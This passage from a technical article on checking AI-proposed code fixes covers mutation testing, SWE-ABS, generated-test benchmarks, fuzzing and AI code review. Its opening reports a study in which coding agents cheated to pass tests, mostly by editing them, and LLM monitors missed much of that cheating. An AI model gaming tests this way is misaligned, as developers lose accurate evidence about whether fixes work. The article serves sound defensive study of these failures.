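| Make the tests read-only | Stops edits to tests but not other methods | Better than with hidden tests |
| Let the agent stop and call for a person | GPT-5 falls from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, Claude Opus 4.1 much less | Agents solve slightly fewer |
| Give stricter instructions | GPT-5 falls from 66% to 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% | Not reported for these tasks |
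| Allow one submission instead of up to ten | Average falls from 38% to 33% | Average falls from 83% to 80% |

The percentages are for the tasks with contradictory assertions. Making the tests read-only worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, because the Claude models mostly passed by editing tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, some of which don't require changing the tests.

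Letting the agent stop had a large effect, which suggests that the original set-up caused some of the cheating. Agents were instructed to stop if a test was wrong, but the program running the experiment kept prompting them for another submission. A team that defines "done" as a passing CI run can create the same conflict, because the agent has no other way to finish.

Reviewing the agent's work afterwards is less reliable. Zhong and colleagues used language models to monitor the agents, and these monitors detected 86–89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

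All the models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier. The newer Claude models tested cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the rates don't reliably predict how often current agents cheat.

Hiding or locking tests protects only tests that exist before the agent starts. In the voucher case, the agent wrote the only test of the new behaviour, so it could pass that test without breaking any rule against editing existing tests.

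## Stronger generated tests: do they reject wrong fixes and keep right ones?

An agent's own tests can repeat its mistake, so a team can have another tool write more tests for the same change. The extra tests help only if they reject wrong patches and pass correct ones. Mutation testing, which adds small faults to a program, can measure how well tests detect wrong code.

### Coverage and mutation score on the same code

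The following function is invented. A shop charges $5 for delivery, or nothing on orders of at least $50. Express delivery adds $10. Order totals are whole dollars.

```python
def delivery(total, express):
    cost = 0 if total >= 50 else 5
    if express:
        cost += 10
    return cost

def test_delivery():
    assert delivery(60, express=False) == 0
    assert delivery(20, express=True) > 0
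```

The test runs every line of `delivery`, so line coverage is 100%. A mutation tool makes one change to the function at a time and reruns the test on each changed version, called a mutant.

| Change | Effect | Does the test fail? |
|---|---|---|
| `0 if` becomes `1 if` | Large orders pay $1 | Yes |
| `if express` becomes `if not express` | The wrong orders pay the surcharge | Yes |
| `+= 10` becomes `-= 10` | Express lowers the price | Yes |
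| `else 5` becomes `else 6` | Small orders pay $6 | No |
| `>= 50` becomes `> 50` | A $50 order pays $5 | No |
| `>= 50` becomes `> 49` | None, since totals are whole dollars | No |

The mutation score is the share of planted faults that the tests detect, excluding changes that don't affect behaviour. Here it is 3/(6 − 1), or 60%. The score rises to 100% if the second assertion requires exactly 15 and a third checks that a $50 order is charged nothing. It falls to zero if the test makes the same calls but asserts nothing, although coverage is 100% in all three cases.

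The last change in the table produces an equivalent mutant, which behaves exactly like the original code. No general method can identify all equivalent mutants, so mutation scores often include a few that no test could detect.

As in the voucher example, a test can also score well while enforcing the wrong rule.

### Meta's tests for privacy faults

Mutation tools have traditionally made mechanical changes like those in the table. A language model can instead plant a particular kind of fault. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system Meta used to guard against privacy bugs in its Android apps.

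ACH starts from a past privacy bug. It prompts a model, Llama 3.1 70B, to add a similar bug to existing code, and keeps the faulty version if it compiles and passes the current tests. The model then writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the faulty version, so each new test catches a fault that the existing tests missed.

ACH generated 31,677 mutants across 10,795 classes. Of these, 9,095 compiled and passed the existing tests, and ACH classified 4,660 of those as changing the code's behaviour. It produced 571 tests, of which 277 covered no new lines, so a tool that kept only tests that raised coverage would have discarded them.

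Foster and colleagues also compared ACH with TestGen-LLM, an earlier Meta tool that aims for coverage. TestGen-LLM wrote tests for 32% of the classes and ACH for 5.3%, but TestGen-LLM's tests caught only 2.4% of the mutants, while ACH's caught 15%. The comparison favours ACH because it wrote its tests to catch these mutants. Also, 70% of the mutants TestGen-LLM missed were in classes for which it had written no tests.

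Some of the planted faults were equivalent mutants, meaning they didn't change how the code behaved. In a sample of 381 mutants, 93 differed from the original only by a comment, such as a note that the code no longer checked a user's status. The model used to detect equivalent mutants often mistook these for real faults because of the comment. It found 47% of the equivalent mutants at first, and 96% after simple preprocessing removed added comments and identical copies.

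Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140 (73%), though they considered only 36% relevant to privacy. Standards differed between teams. WhatsApp's engineers accepted 50 of 91 tests, and Messenger's accepted 90 of 100. Acceptance means that an engineer thought the test was worth keeping, not that it later caught a real bug.

### SWE-ABS: planting wrong fixes

ACH's tests protect existing behaviour against future changes. Yu and colleagues used planted faults to test particular fixes. In SWE-ABS, released in March 2026, they strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified and reran the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 top-ranked systems at the end of 2025.

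SWE-ABS begins with code that the tests may not reach:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and writes more tests.
2. It reviews its own tests and loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message.
3. An analysis tool finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the patched lines or depend on them.
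4. A coverage tool lists the ones that no test has run, and GPT-5 writes tests to run them.

It then looks for wrong behaviour that the tests accept:

1. GPT-5 writes up to two wrong patches per task that still pass the developers' tests.
2. Three language-model judges vote on whether each patch concerns the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the reference patch.
3. If a wrong patch passes the new tests, GPT-5 adds a test that fails it. If a patch equivalent to the reference fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

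One planted patch was for astropy, an astronomy library. An issue asked astropy to ignore upper and lower case when reading a certain file format, in which `NO` marks a missing value:

```python
if v.upper() == "NO":           # reference patch
if v == "NO" or v == "no":      # planted wrong patch
```

The developers' tests contain only `NO` and `no`, so they pass with either version. A test with `No` distinguishes the two versions. Coverage couldn't have revealed the gap, because the tests already ran this line.

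Yu and colleagues counted a task as strengthened if at least one patch that had passed the original tests failed the new ones:

| Tests used | Tasks strengthened (of 500) | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's initial tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| With tests for missed lines | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With tests against planted patches | 251 | 14.6 points |

Showing a capable model the reference patch and asking it for more tests had the largest effect. The coverage step added 8 tasks, and the planted patches added 53.

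Altogether, 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%) failed the new tests. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place, and the second-place system took the lead with 65.4%. All 30 systems changed rank, but the original scores spanned only 8.4 points, so small score changes could alter a system's rank, and 14 systems moved by just one or two places. Some moved much further. One dropped from 7th to 18th and another rose from 25th to 14th, so a buyer choosing by rank could easily have chosen differently.

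Many of the rejected patches were plainly wrong. In one Django issue, a "Save as new" button, which copies a record, should appear for users with permission to add records. An agent's patch also required permission to change them, and the original tests didn't include a user who could add records but not change them.

### Were the rejections fair?

SWE-ABS includes steps to loosen tests, but some unfair ones remained. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests requiring details of the reference patch. One task was to fix a pytest crash that occurred when printing certain binary values. The developers' fix happened to shorten the printed value to 42 characters, and a generated test required every fix to do the same.

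Yu and colleagues corrected these tests by hand, and the results above include the corrections. Leaving out the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2% of the total. The true figures could be higher or lower, because the researchers who built the tool also decided which of its tests were fair.

They report unfair tests on 53 of 500 tasks (10.6%). The share of rejections that are unfair matters more to a team considering such a tool. The tool's tests rejected at least one patch on 206 of the other 447 tasks. If they also rejected at least one on each of the 53, about a fifth of the tasks with a rejection (53 of 259) had an unfair test.

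Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In a Django task, 25 patches failed because they didn't convert a database password to text before passing it on, which causes an error if the password is a number. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, asks for a different way to start a program and doesn't mention numeric passwords. A maintainer might consider the missing conversion a bug or might say that a password is always text.

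The method also strengthened the tests for 97 of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks (64.7%). This isn't evidence that Pro's tests are weaker than Verified's, because the Pro sample included only tasks that at least one system had passed. The 500 Verified tasks may include some with no passing patch, and those can't count as strengthened.

SWE-ABS cost about $2.50 and took 18.5 minutes per task. That would be acceptable for many pull requests, but the tool needs a reference patch, which a new pull request normally doesn't have.

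### SWEPatchTest: judging many patches without the answer

The benchmark *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents an issue and the faulty code, but not the reference patch, and had them write tests. It then ran each set of tests on the faulty code, the reference patch and other patches that AI agents had written for the same issue. The 619 tasks come with 27,749 correct patches and 54,830 incorrect ones, or about 133 patches per task in total.

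Good tests should reproduce the issue, as a fail-to-pass test does, but also accept the correct patches and reject the incorrect ones. These are the results for five of the twelve agents:

| Agent's model | Reproduces the issue | Rejects incorrect patches | Accepts correct patches | Gets everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
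| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

The last column is the share of tasks on which the tests reproduced the issue and classified every patch correctly. This is a strict standard, since there are 133 patches per task and a single misclassified patch means failing it. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected every incorrect patch on 47.7% of tasks and accepted every correct one on 28.6%, but seldom did both on the same task. Its lead over the two Claude models below it in the table is within the margin of error.

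The rejection rate alone is misleading, since a test that always fails would reject 100% of wrong patches. Suppose an agent submits 100 patches, of which 70 are correct, and GPT-5.6 Sol's average rates apply. The tests accept about 35 of the correct patches and at most 3 or 4 of the 30 wrong ones, so a patch that passes is very likely to be correct. But the tests also block the other 35 correct patches, which make up more than half of the blocked patches. Developers may start to ignore the failures, as some do with flaky tests.

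At Claude Opus 4.8's rates, the tests would accept about 54 of the correct patches and up to 8 of the wrong ones. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong merge would do compared with the time a person would spend looking at a blocked patch, so a payment service and an internal dashboard could reasonably choose differently.

The imbalance was worst on the 110 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. There, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 96.8% of incorrect patches but accepted only 34.3% of correct ones.

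### Two mistakes in one test

Both errors can occur in the same test, as in one that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for Caddy, a web server. Caddy's `default_bind` setting lists the network addresses it should use. According to the issue, Caddy failed to start if the setting contained more than one address. The generated test failed on the faulty code and passed with the reference patch, which is all that many earlier benchmarks required of a test.

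The test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch that fails the official tests. It also required an error message if the setting was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests require, so it rejected a patch that passes the official tests. Across all the patches for this task, it rejected 66.2% of the incorrect ones and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones.

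The issue doesn't mention order or empty settings. A test writer has to guess at such details, and the official tests reflect one set of guesses.

In the benchmark, Lu and colleagues label a patch correct if it passes the official tests. They used a language model and a manual review to exclude tasks whose official tests looked weak or too strict, but a generated test still loses credit when it catches a real fault that the official tests miss.

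Every incorrect patch in the collection fails the official tests. The high rejection rates therefore don't show that generated tests would catch the plausible but wrong patches in SWE-ABS, which passed their official tests and may be harder to detect. But Lu and colleagues removed tasks whose issues most agents could easily reproduce, so generated tests may do better on everyday bugs than these rates suggest.

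Agents can get better at writing such tests. Lu and colleagues trained a smaller model on examples of test writing, chosen partly for how well the tests accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones. The share of tasks the model got entirely right rose from 1.3% to 3.9%, and it also became better at fixing bugs.

### Fuzzing security fixes

Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. The tool doesn't need to work out any expected answers, because a crash is wrong whatever the program was supposed to output.

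Meta (2025) used fuzzing to check AI-written security fixes in AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. In a trial on 113 of the simpler ones, a basic repair program gave a language model the crash report and the code involved. The program accepted a patch if the code compiled and the original input no longer crashed it. Meta then fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes and compared its behaviour with that of the developers' fix.

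The repair program found an acceptable patch for about 60% of the vulnerabilities with each of several models, but only 5–11% had a patch that survived the further checks. For one of the models, Llama 4 Maverick, security experts also reviewed the patches that had passed fuzzing:

| Check | Patches remaining |
|---|---|
| Compiles, and the original input no longer crashes it | 73 |
| Ten minutes of fuzzing | 44 |
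| Comparison with the developers' fix | 12 |
| Experts' review | 5 |

If the experts were right and no patch that failed fuzzing was correct, 68 of the 73 patches that stopped the crash were wrong. Stopping the original crash is like passing a single fail-to-pass test, and here it was poor evidence of a fix.

Meta's introductory example shows why the absence of a crash is not enough. The faulty program copies text of any length into a space for eight characters. Meta's sample fix limits the copy:

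```c
char buffer[8];
strncpy(buffer, input, sizeof(buffer) - 1);   // at most 7 characters
buffer[sizeof(buffer) - 1] = '\0';            // marks the end
```

This can't overflow, so fuzzing would find nothing wrong with it. But if a user enters `12345678`, the program silently drops the 8. That may be acceptable for a greeting but a serious error for an account number. A different fix could reject long input or make more room, and fuzzing can't show which of these behaviors the specification requires.

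The comparison with the developers' fix, a form of differential testing, can detect such changes. It runs both versions on inputs from the fuzzer, pauses each one after the patched code returns, and compares the values in memory. To avoid false alarms, it runs each input three times and ignores any value that varies between runs. It also skips fields whose names contain "time" or "build". If both versions time out, it counts them as the same.

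This comparison caught 32 of the 39 patches that the experts rejected. It also accepted all 5 that the experts considered correct, but with so few cases, its true acceptance rate could be as low as 55%, the rate at which five acceptances in a row would have a 5% chance. Meta presents the trial as preliminary, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

Some patches just removed the code that crashed, as GenProg's patches had done a decade earlier. Meta saw this more often when the model kept retrying within the same conversation, and suggests letting the model report that it can't fix the bug.

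### Where the expected answer comes from

SWE-ABS and AutoPatchBench both rely on the developers' fix, as PatchDiff did when it searched for differences between patches. A team deciding whether to merge an agent's patch usually has no such fix. A tool that writes tests for the patch must therefore get its expected answers from somewhere else, and each alternative leaves something unchecked.

The patched code is the easiest place to get a generated test's expected results, but also the worst. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites work by Konstantinou and colleagues, who found that language models tend to write assertions that record what the code does instead of what it should do. When the models wrote tests from faulty code, the tests' fault detection fell from 25% to about 14%.

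The issue report is a more independent source of tests. Some repair tools have a model write a script to reproduce the reported problem, keep the script if it fails on the old code, and accept a patch if the script then passes. This requires no reference patch. But *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the check shows only that the script fails, not that it fails for the reported reason. A script with its own mistake also fails on the old code, and may then reject every correct patch.

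*PatchGuru* (2026) describes a tool that infers the expected behaviour from the text of the pull request. That text can include intentions that aren't clear from the code. But if an agent wrote the text, it may repeat the agent's misreading of the issue.

A test can also check a general rule instead of an exact answer. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) describes such properties and contracts as established ways to state what software should do when nobody can supply its full output. For example, the rule "a customer pays at most once per purchase" was enough to expose the double charge. The paper also covers repairs needed because other software changed. After such a repair, the program should behave as it did before, so its old behaviour provides the expected answers.

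### Asking whether a change was intended

Comparing old and new behaviour can help with ordinary changes too, as long as a person judges the differences. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for tests that pass on the old code and fail on the proposed change. It infers the author's intent from the change's title, summary and code, then lists ways the implementation could go wrong. For each risk, it plants a matching fault in the old code and writes a test that catches the fault. It then runs these tests on the real change.

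This method found at least one failing test for 7.9% of the changes, compared with 1.6% to 3.6% for tests that Meta's older tools wrote without seeing the change. Most such failures are harmless, because changes are often meant to alter behaviour. Rules and language models therefore filtered the failures, which cut the number that people had to review by about 70%.

In September and October 2025, Meta's researchers messaged 41 engineers to ask whether a change in behaviour was intended. Eight of the messages had found real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. The other engineers needed only a few minutes to answer. A success rate of about one in five would be poor for a test that blocks a merge, but it is good for a question that takes minutes to answer. The system ran only on changes that Meta had already flagged as risky, so it would probably find fewer bugs per message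 on other changes.

A test of this kind could catch the double charge. If the gateway replies late, a test that allows at most one charge would pass on the old code, which never retried, and fail on the patch.

It is less useful when the old behaviour was also wrong. In the voucher example, the old code charged $36 for an order that should have cost $31.50, and the agent's patch charged $31. A test that expects the old code's exact total would also reject the correct fix. At most, the system could show an engineer that the total had changed from $36 to $31 and prompt her to confirm that this was intended. To notice the missing 50 cents, she would have to read the bug report and calculate the correct total herself.

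## What to check before merging an AI-proposed fix

No single check would have caught the wrong fixes in all the earlier cases, and few teams can run every check on every patch. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort, since a patch that fails them doesn't need the rest. The table shows roughly how much effort each check takes for a fix of a few lines in a project that already has automated tests.

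| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the required behaviour and the cause of the defect | Fixes for the wrong problem | Requirements nobody thinks of | 5–10 minutes of a person's time |
| Run the new test on the old code and read the failure | Tests that pass without the fix or fail for another reason | A wrong expected value | One short test run |
| Run the full suite and list the changed lines that no test ran | Damage to behaviour that older tests check | Behaviour that no test checks | Minutes to hours of machine time |
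| Read changes to tests, mocks, retries, skips and timeouts separately | Loosened assertions and suppressed failures | Gaps that were there before | A few minutes of reading |
| Rerun timing-sensitive tests under load | Slowdowns and races | Faults that need a condition the load doesn't create | Hours of machine time |
| Plant faults in the changed lines | Tests too weak to notice a fault | Missing logic, or a wrong rule that the tests share | Machine time, plus minutes per undetected fault |
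| Compare old and new behaviour on inputs the fix should not affect | Side effects | Faults that both versions share | Setting up the comparison, plus minutes per difference |
| Have someone other than the fix's author write or hold back some tests | The author's misreadings | Misreadings that both people share | Half an hour or more |
| Human review | Unsuitable designs and unclear code | Faults that appear only when the code runs | 15 minutes to an hour or more |
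| Release in stages, with a way back | Faults that only real use triggers | Faults that nobody monitors | Days of waiting |

### The double-charge fix, check by check

In the payment example, an agent's patch tries a charge up to three times without a key that identifies repeats, so a customer pays twice if the first charge succeeds but its reply is late.

The bug report mentions only error pages, but the fix must also ensure that each purchase leads to one charge, however many requests it takes. "The gateway timed out" is also an incomplete explanation of the cause. A developer can look up a few of the failed payments in the gateway's records. If any went through, a plain retry would charge those customers again. This check could stop the patch before anyone runs a test, but only if the developer thinks to do it.

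The agent's test passes the second check because it fails on the old code for the right reason, the timeout from the bug report. The check is still useful because it exposes tests that can't fail. In *The Problem With Your AI Tests*, Bromley describes a refund test that expects an amount of 500 if the refund succeeds and any error code otherwise. If the bug makes every refund end in an error, the test passes on the old code, so a pass on the new code is no evidence of a fix.

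The full suite passes too, because the older tests use a mock that responds immediately. A coverage report shows that no test runs the patch's last line, `raise PaymentFailed()`. Dipongkor and colleagues found that tests never ran 82.3% of the error-raising lines that agents added in Python and 67.5% of those in Java. But the coverage report doesn't reveal the double charge, which happens in lines that the agent's test runs.

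Reviewers are more likely to find the bug if they read the test changes separately. The patch adds a retry and a mock of the payment gateway, so both need checking. The mock's first response is a timeout, and nothing records whether the gateway had already taken the $40. If it had, the retry could take the money again.

Bromley has an AI agent do this kind of reading. It looks for vague assertions, branches inside tests, missing edge cases, and expected values that a test calculates the same way the product does. He reports that it found issues in 30% of one project's pull requests, but he doesn't say how many of them a person confirmed. The payment test checks for the exact status "ok" and has no branches, so only the search for missing edge cases could lead the agent to the late reply.

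Reviewers should also check for deleted tests. Dipongkor and colleagues counted 82 deleted tests and 31 new ones in a small group of Java pull requests where the agents' test changes added no coverage, even though some changed lines remained untested. Some of the deletions may have been right, but a reviewer should see a reason for each.

Rerunning the agent's test under load won't show how the fix handles a late reply, because the mock replies instantly however busy the machine is. A test against the gateway's sandbox can fail, but if 1% of replies are late, it takes about 300 payments to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Deliberately delaying a reply tests this case in a single run.

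Planting faults in the patch reveals some gaps in its tests. The agent's test still passes if a mutation tool deletes the final `raise` or changes the timeout from 5 seconds to 50. Neither result exposes the double charge, because a missing key causes it and mutation tools alter only existing code. The method works better on the corrected patch. If a developer deletes the key from it, the agent's test still passes but a test that counts charges fails, so she knows to keep the test that counts charges.

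Comparing old and new behaviour does expose the fault, as long as the inputs include a late first reply:

| | Customer sees | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | Error page | 1 |
| Agent's patch | Confirmation | 2 |
| Retry with one key | Confirmation | 1 |

The fix should change what the customer sees without changing the number of charges. A tool that compared only the values `pay` returns would report the intended change but miss the change in the number of charges. Such comparisons can also take a lot of computing. Becker and colleagues run Meta's version overnight on spare capacity.

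A test by someone who knows the requirement but hasn't seen the patch would probably count charges. The assertion "exactly one charge", combined with a delayed reply, rejects the agent's patch and accepts a retry that reuses one key. Starting from "one purchase, one charge" can also reveal a fault in that repaired version. If all three replies are late, the gateway charges once and the customer still sees an error page. She clicks again, which starts a new call to `pay` with a new key, and she pays a second time. The key therefore has to belong to the order:

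```python
def test_second_click_does_not_pay_twice():
    gateway = LateReplyGateway(late=3)     # first three replies are late
    with raises(PaymentFailed):
        pay(gateway, 40, order="A17")
    assert pay(gateway, 40, order="A17").status == "ok"
    assert len(gateway.charges) == 1
```

A patch that creates its key inside `pay` passes the test with a single late reply but fails this one with two charges.

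A reviewer who has worked with payments will probably notice within a minute that a retry lacks an idempotency key, but a reviewer without that experience could miss it because the loop is short and the test passes.

If the patch gets past the reviewer, a staged release limits the damage. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at Meta typically release a change in increments, watch logs and other measurements, and roll it back if necessary. Suppose the shop takes 10,000 payments a day and one reply in 2,000 is late. A full release would cause five double charges a day. A release to 5% of customers would cause one every four days on average, but the shop would need 12 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

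Somebody also has to monitor charges per order, because the patch reduces error pages and a dashboard of failed payments would show an improvement. Reverting the patch prevents further double charges, but the shop still has to refund the customers who paid twice.

### What AI reviewers find after CI passes

An AI review costs a few dollars, so it fits between the automatic checks and the human review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI reviewers find real bugs, using 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request had a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. A human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the merge in half of them, while in the rest nobody reported it until afterwards. The AI reviewers received the change, its description and the project's code, but were not told there was a bug.

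Claude Opus 5 did best. Its five most serious comments included the known bug in 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second, at an average of $2.97 and about ten minutes per review. The second figure better shows what AI review adds to CI, because those bugs had got past the project's human reviewers and any tests it ran. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found 47.7% of the bugs across both groups, while Opus 5, released in July, found 71.9%.

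The study can't measure how often these reviewers would object to a sound fix, because every pull request in it contains a bug. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review, so a team that blocked every patch that received a comment would merge almost nothing. A person has to decide which comments matter.

Yang and colleagues also report that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. That number follows from the benchmark's design, in which people had found every bug in one half and none in the other. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs in the second half, so the combined rate is (100 + 64.2)/2 = 82.1%. A particular team's reviewers could do much better or worse.

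After adjusting for size and other features, Yang and colleagues found that an AI reviewer's odds of detecting a bug were about half as high in a bug-fixing pull request as in one that added a feature. They suggest that the reviewer concentrates on whether the fix works and pays less attention to what else it breaks. The odds were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines as when it wasn't. The double charge isn't visible there unless the reviewer knows what a timeout means when calling a payment gateway.

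Detection also fell by as much as 25.5% in two large private codebases. Fewer bugs there were visible in the changed lines, but that explained only a fifth of the gap. The models may also have lacked knowledge of the company's software, or may have seen some of the public projects' later fixes during training.

The six large frontier models that Yang and colleagues tested as code reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%, so most failures came from misjudging code they had opened. In one pull request to Selenium, a browser-testing tool, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both claimed it was correct. An agent that describes its retry as safe could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way. Hiding the description during a first review might help, though the study didn't test this.

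Asking an AI reviewer for more comments doesn't reliably catch more bugs. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found a trade-off between detecting every issue and avoiding spurious findings. When Yang and colleagues asked Opus 5 to be more comprehensive, its comments rose from about six per review to ten, but its top five comments caught no more bugs overall. The same request raised GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate by 5.3 percentage points and added one or two comments per review.

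Two benchmarks from March 2026 gave much lower detection rates. No model in *SWE-PRBench* (2026) found more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, and the tools in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found about 40%. Both benchmarks used earlier systems and measured agreement with human reviewers' comments, which can concern design or maintainability as well as bugs.

Merge rates are weak evidence of whether AI review works. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of agents' pull requests when only review bots had commented and 68.4% when only people had. The paper presents this as evidence that bots can't replace human reviewers. But maintainers may have ignored pull requests they didn't want, leaving only bot comments on them, and a reviewer that exposes wrong patches should lower the merge rate.

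*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues the opposite, that coding agents can displace human review. It calls SWE-bench results the most direct evidence of what agents can do, noting that the best agents solved over 70% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by late 2025. But the benchmark counts a task as solved when the patch passes its tests, and stronger tests by Yu and colleagues rejected 19.8% of such patches. SWE-bench also measures how well an agent writes a fix, which is a different skill from noticing that someone else's fix is wrong.

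Models that solve more tasks don't necessarily write better code. In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of two families, Claude and DeepSeek, on tasks that both had solved. The newer models solved more tasks overall, but their patches showed no significant difference in quality when measured with code-analysis tools.

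### How much a second check adds

Let *c* be the share of patches that are correct before a check, *a* the share of correct patches that pass it, and *b* the share of incorrect patches that pass it. The share of accepted patches that are correct is then:

*ca* / (*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*)

The example below uses illustrative values, starting with 100 patches and *c* = 0.6. The first check has *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, and the second has *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.3.

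| | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After the first check | 54 | 8 | 87% |
| After a second, independent check | 51.3 | 2.4 | 96% |

The second check is more lenient than the first but still removes most of the remaining wrong patches, though only if the two checks are independent. In that case, it accepts 30% of the eight wrong patches that passed the first check, the same rate as for wrong patches in general. If it mostly misses the same faults as the first check and accepts 90% of the eight, 7.2 wrong patches remain. The share of accepted patches that are correct then rises only to 88%, and the team has also lost nearly three correct patches.

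In the payment example, the agent's test, a thousand reruns of it, and a comparison of return values all fail to check the number of charges, so doing all three is no more likely to catch this fault than doing one.

Rerunning CI may provide no new information. An agent that keeps working until CI passes submits only patches that pass, so running the same tests again has *a* = *b* = 1 and leaves *c* unchanged. The team should therefore estimate *c* from the patches it receives, taking into account how hard the bugs were. If only 10% of those patches are correct, the first check in the table raises that share to just 33%.

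Lu and colleagues measured rates that a team could use for *a* and *b*. On their SWE-bench Multilingual tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted 79.2% of correct patches and rejected 82.6% of incorrect ones. With *c* = 0.6, about 87% of the accepted patches would be correct, the same as in the illustration. With the rates from the harder DeepSWE tasks, 94% of the accepted patches would be correct, but the tests would block 39 of the 60 correct patches. Wrong patches that have already passed a project's CI are probably harder to catch, so *b* would be higher for them.

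### The check that each case needed

A useful second check observes something that the first one ignored. In the earlier cases, these checks would have exposed the gap:

| Case | Gap | Check |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg, libtiff | Most test scripts checked only the exit code | Plant faults that change the output |
| GenProg, deleted overflow check | No test used a size that overflows | Compare old and new code on such a size |
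| SWE-bench Verified, Django sessions | The benchmark ran only some of the test files | Run the full suite |
| SWE-bench Verified, sympy points | No test tried an imaginary coordinate with evaluation off | Compare old and new code on that input |
| Chromium's reruns | One pass cancels earlier failures | Compare how often old and new code fail under the same load |
| SAP HANA's time limits, and the lock | A longer limit also accepts slower code | Read timeout changes separately and time both versions |
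| Uber's relaxed mock | The test no longer required a call | Delete the call and see whether the test fails |
| METR's refused pull requests | Tests ignored code quality and missed some faults | Human review |
| The discount voucher | The fix and its test shared a misreading | Get the expected total from the person who reported the bug |
| SWE-ABS, astropy's `NO` | Tests tried only two spellings | Plant a fix that handles only those two |

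Several of these checks are quick once someone knows where to look. Guessing which gap a new patch has is harder, so a team needs a rule for how far to search.

### Matching the checks to the risk

The effort should depend on what a wrong change could damage:

| Risk | Examples | Suggested checks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Dead code, an internal page | The requirement and cause, a fail-to-pass test for any bug fix, the full suite, a separate look at test changes, AI review |
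| Medium | Ordinary product behaviour | Also planted faults or a comparison with the old code, and human review |
| High | Money, access rights, stored data, concurrency | All ten, with expected results from someone other than the fix's author |

Yang and colleagues would let AI handle only small, low-consequence changes on its own. They also recommend splitting up pull requests that mix unrelated changes, since AI reviewers found fewer bugs in large or mixed ones.

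Meta has published a detailed policy for merging low-risk changes without a human reviewer. Adams and colleagues report that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share that received a review within 24 hours fell. Meta's system, RADAR, handles changes from several sources, including an AI agent called RACER. RACER follows saved instructions, each for one kind of task, such as removing dead code. For RADAR to merge one of its changes automatically, all of these conditions must hold:

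- The instructions have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and have a low rate of reversals and rejections.
- A model that predicts incidents ranks the change among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the instructions are on an approved list.
- An AI reviewer finds no sign of risk and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.
- The change doesn't touch code that falls under financial-reporting rules, is open source or needs an additional review.

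RADAR then waits for a set period when a person can still reject the change. It also excludes instructions with words such as "test" in their name, so agents don't change the test infrastructure without human oversight.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Developers reverted the changes it merged at a third of the rate of other changes, and those it merged caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Lower rates are to be expected because RADAR selects changes that already look safe, and Meta didn't compare similar changes with and without human review. The figures are good evidence that automatic merging can work for changes that look safe, but they don't show what would happen with riskier fixes.

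The double-charge patch is one such fix. RADAR's AI reviewer treats defensive code and better error handling as signs of safety, and a retry after a timeout could look like either. A rule against automatically merging any code that moves money would stop the patch from merging automatically, however safe it looked.

Open-source projects have mostly made rules about the people who contribute. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies on AI contributions, most of them from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub:

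| The policy | Share |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI-assisted code | 83.3% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the code | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose their use of AI | 48.8% |
| Holds the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |
| Forbids AI-assisted code | 14.9% |

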